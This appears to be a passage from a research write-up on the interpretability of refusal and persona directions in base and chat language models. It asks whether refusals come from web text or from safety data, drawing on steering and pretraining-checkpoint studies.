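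A refusal direction doesn't show whether a base model has learned to present itself as an AI. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared the refusal directions of two chat models with their assistant axes, the directions that separate a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. The cosine similarity was −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 97 and 93 degrees, so the two directions are nearly independent in these models. This supports treating refusals and assistant boilerplate as separate phenomena, though neither model is a base model.

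In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how the assistant axis affects base models. They had chat models answer the same questions in their usual character and in up to 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and bard. The axis is the average activation for the usual assistant minus the average for the roles. They added this direction to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and collected 400 continuations of each opening, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", at each steering strength.

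The direction mostly brought out helpful human characters. Continuations about the speaker's job more often described supportive or professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. Self-descriptions more often included traits such as friendly, kind and helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character builds mainly on helpful, harmless people in the pretraining data and gains associations such as being an AI later, in post-training.

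This result is informative because both models date from 2024, when web data could already include ChatGPT's answers. If the base models had closely linked helpfulness with being a chatbot, the direction should often have produced an AI speaker. However, the openings favored human speakers, since people describe their jobs and personalities far more often than machines do. Lu and colleagues also grouped the continuations into eight to ten broad categories, which could hide a small increase in AI speakers. An opening such as "As an assistant, I" would be a fairer test of whether the direction also makes "As an AI language model" more likely.

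Lu and colleagues found that pushing chat models' activations towards the assistant made harmful replies less common when a prompt assigned the model a harmful role. The models usually answered with harmless advice instead of refusing, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. This is consistent with the near-right angles that Zhong and Li measured. Lu and colleagues didn't measure refusals in the base models.

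Lu and colleagues also found that the main dimensions along which characters differ are nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. But both versions processed the same role-played answers, which the chat version had written. The similarity therefore shows that the base model can tell these characters apart when it reads their words, not that it would write as any of them by default.

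### Character traits early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* to learn when directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior form. For each trait, they described a character named Alex who had either the trait or its opposite, and asked the model how Alex would act in various situations. They computed the trait's direction, called a persona vector, as the difference between the average activations on the two sets of continuations.

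Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The effect of the direction for evil had leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, but the direction for humor was still barely effective at the end of pretraining.

The early directions also still worked after post-training. Adding them to the finished Olmo 3 assistant strengthened the corresponding traits, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the directions were already present at the earliest available checkpoint, after 1.4% of pretraining. They generally worked in its finished assistant too, but most of the earlier directions for evil had almost no effect.

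Directions for traits such as sycophancy therefore don't depend on instruction data added late in pretraining, because they appear long before that stage. Whether the same is true of refusal is unknown. None of the four traits was refusal or being an AI, and reversing a direction for harmful behavior does not produce a refusal direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also do not identify which parts of the pretraining data produce the directions.

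### Why a shared mechanism does not identify its source

A base model could learn to refuse from people's letters and forum posts, from ChatGPT's answers on the web, or from refusals that its developer wrote. Chat training starts from the base model's parameters, so it could strengthen whatever refusal mechanism is already there. The base and chat models might therefore share a refusal direction whichever of these sources the base model learned from.

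Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of competing explanations, makes the problem more precise. Let *S* be the finding that the base and chat models share a mechanism. For web contamination and deliberate safety data, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(S | web contamination) / P(S | deliberate safety data)

If *S* has an 80% chance under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same. The finding does lower the probability of a separate claim, that chat training created refusals from nothing.

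The structure of the refusal mechanism might reveal slightly more about where a model's refusals came from than its presence does. In fine-tuning experiments, Labunets found that refusals with varied openings produced activations less concentrated along one direction than refusals that all started the same way. People refuse in many different words, while chatbots often repeat "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". LLaMA 1's refusals might therefore depend on several directions because it learned them from people, and Qwen's on one because it learned them from chatbots. This is speculative, and base Llama 3.1 doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Even if it were true, chatbot refusals copied from the web could produce the same structure as those a developer chose to include in the training data.

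When a refusal direction first appears in training is a more promising clue to its origin. Olmo 3's public checkpoints would let an experimenter look for a working refusal direction just before and just after the mid-training stage that added instruction data, using the same requests and wrapper each time. If the direction appeared only afterwards, the mid-training data would be the most likely source. If it was present throughout most of pretraining, the experimenter could rule out the added instruction data as its origin, but would still have to separate the effect of people's refusals in the web pages from that of chatbot text.
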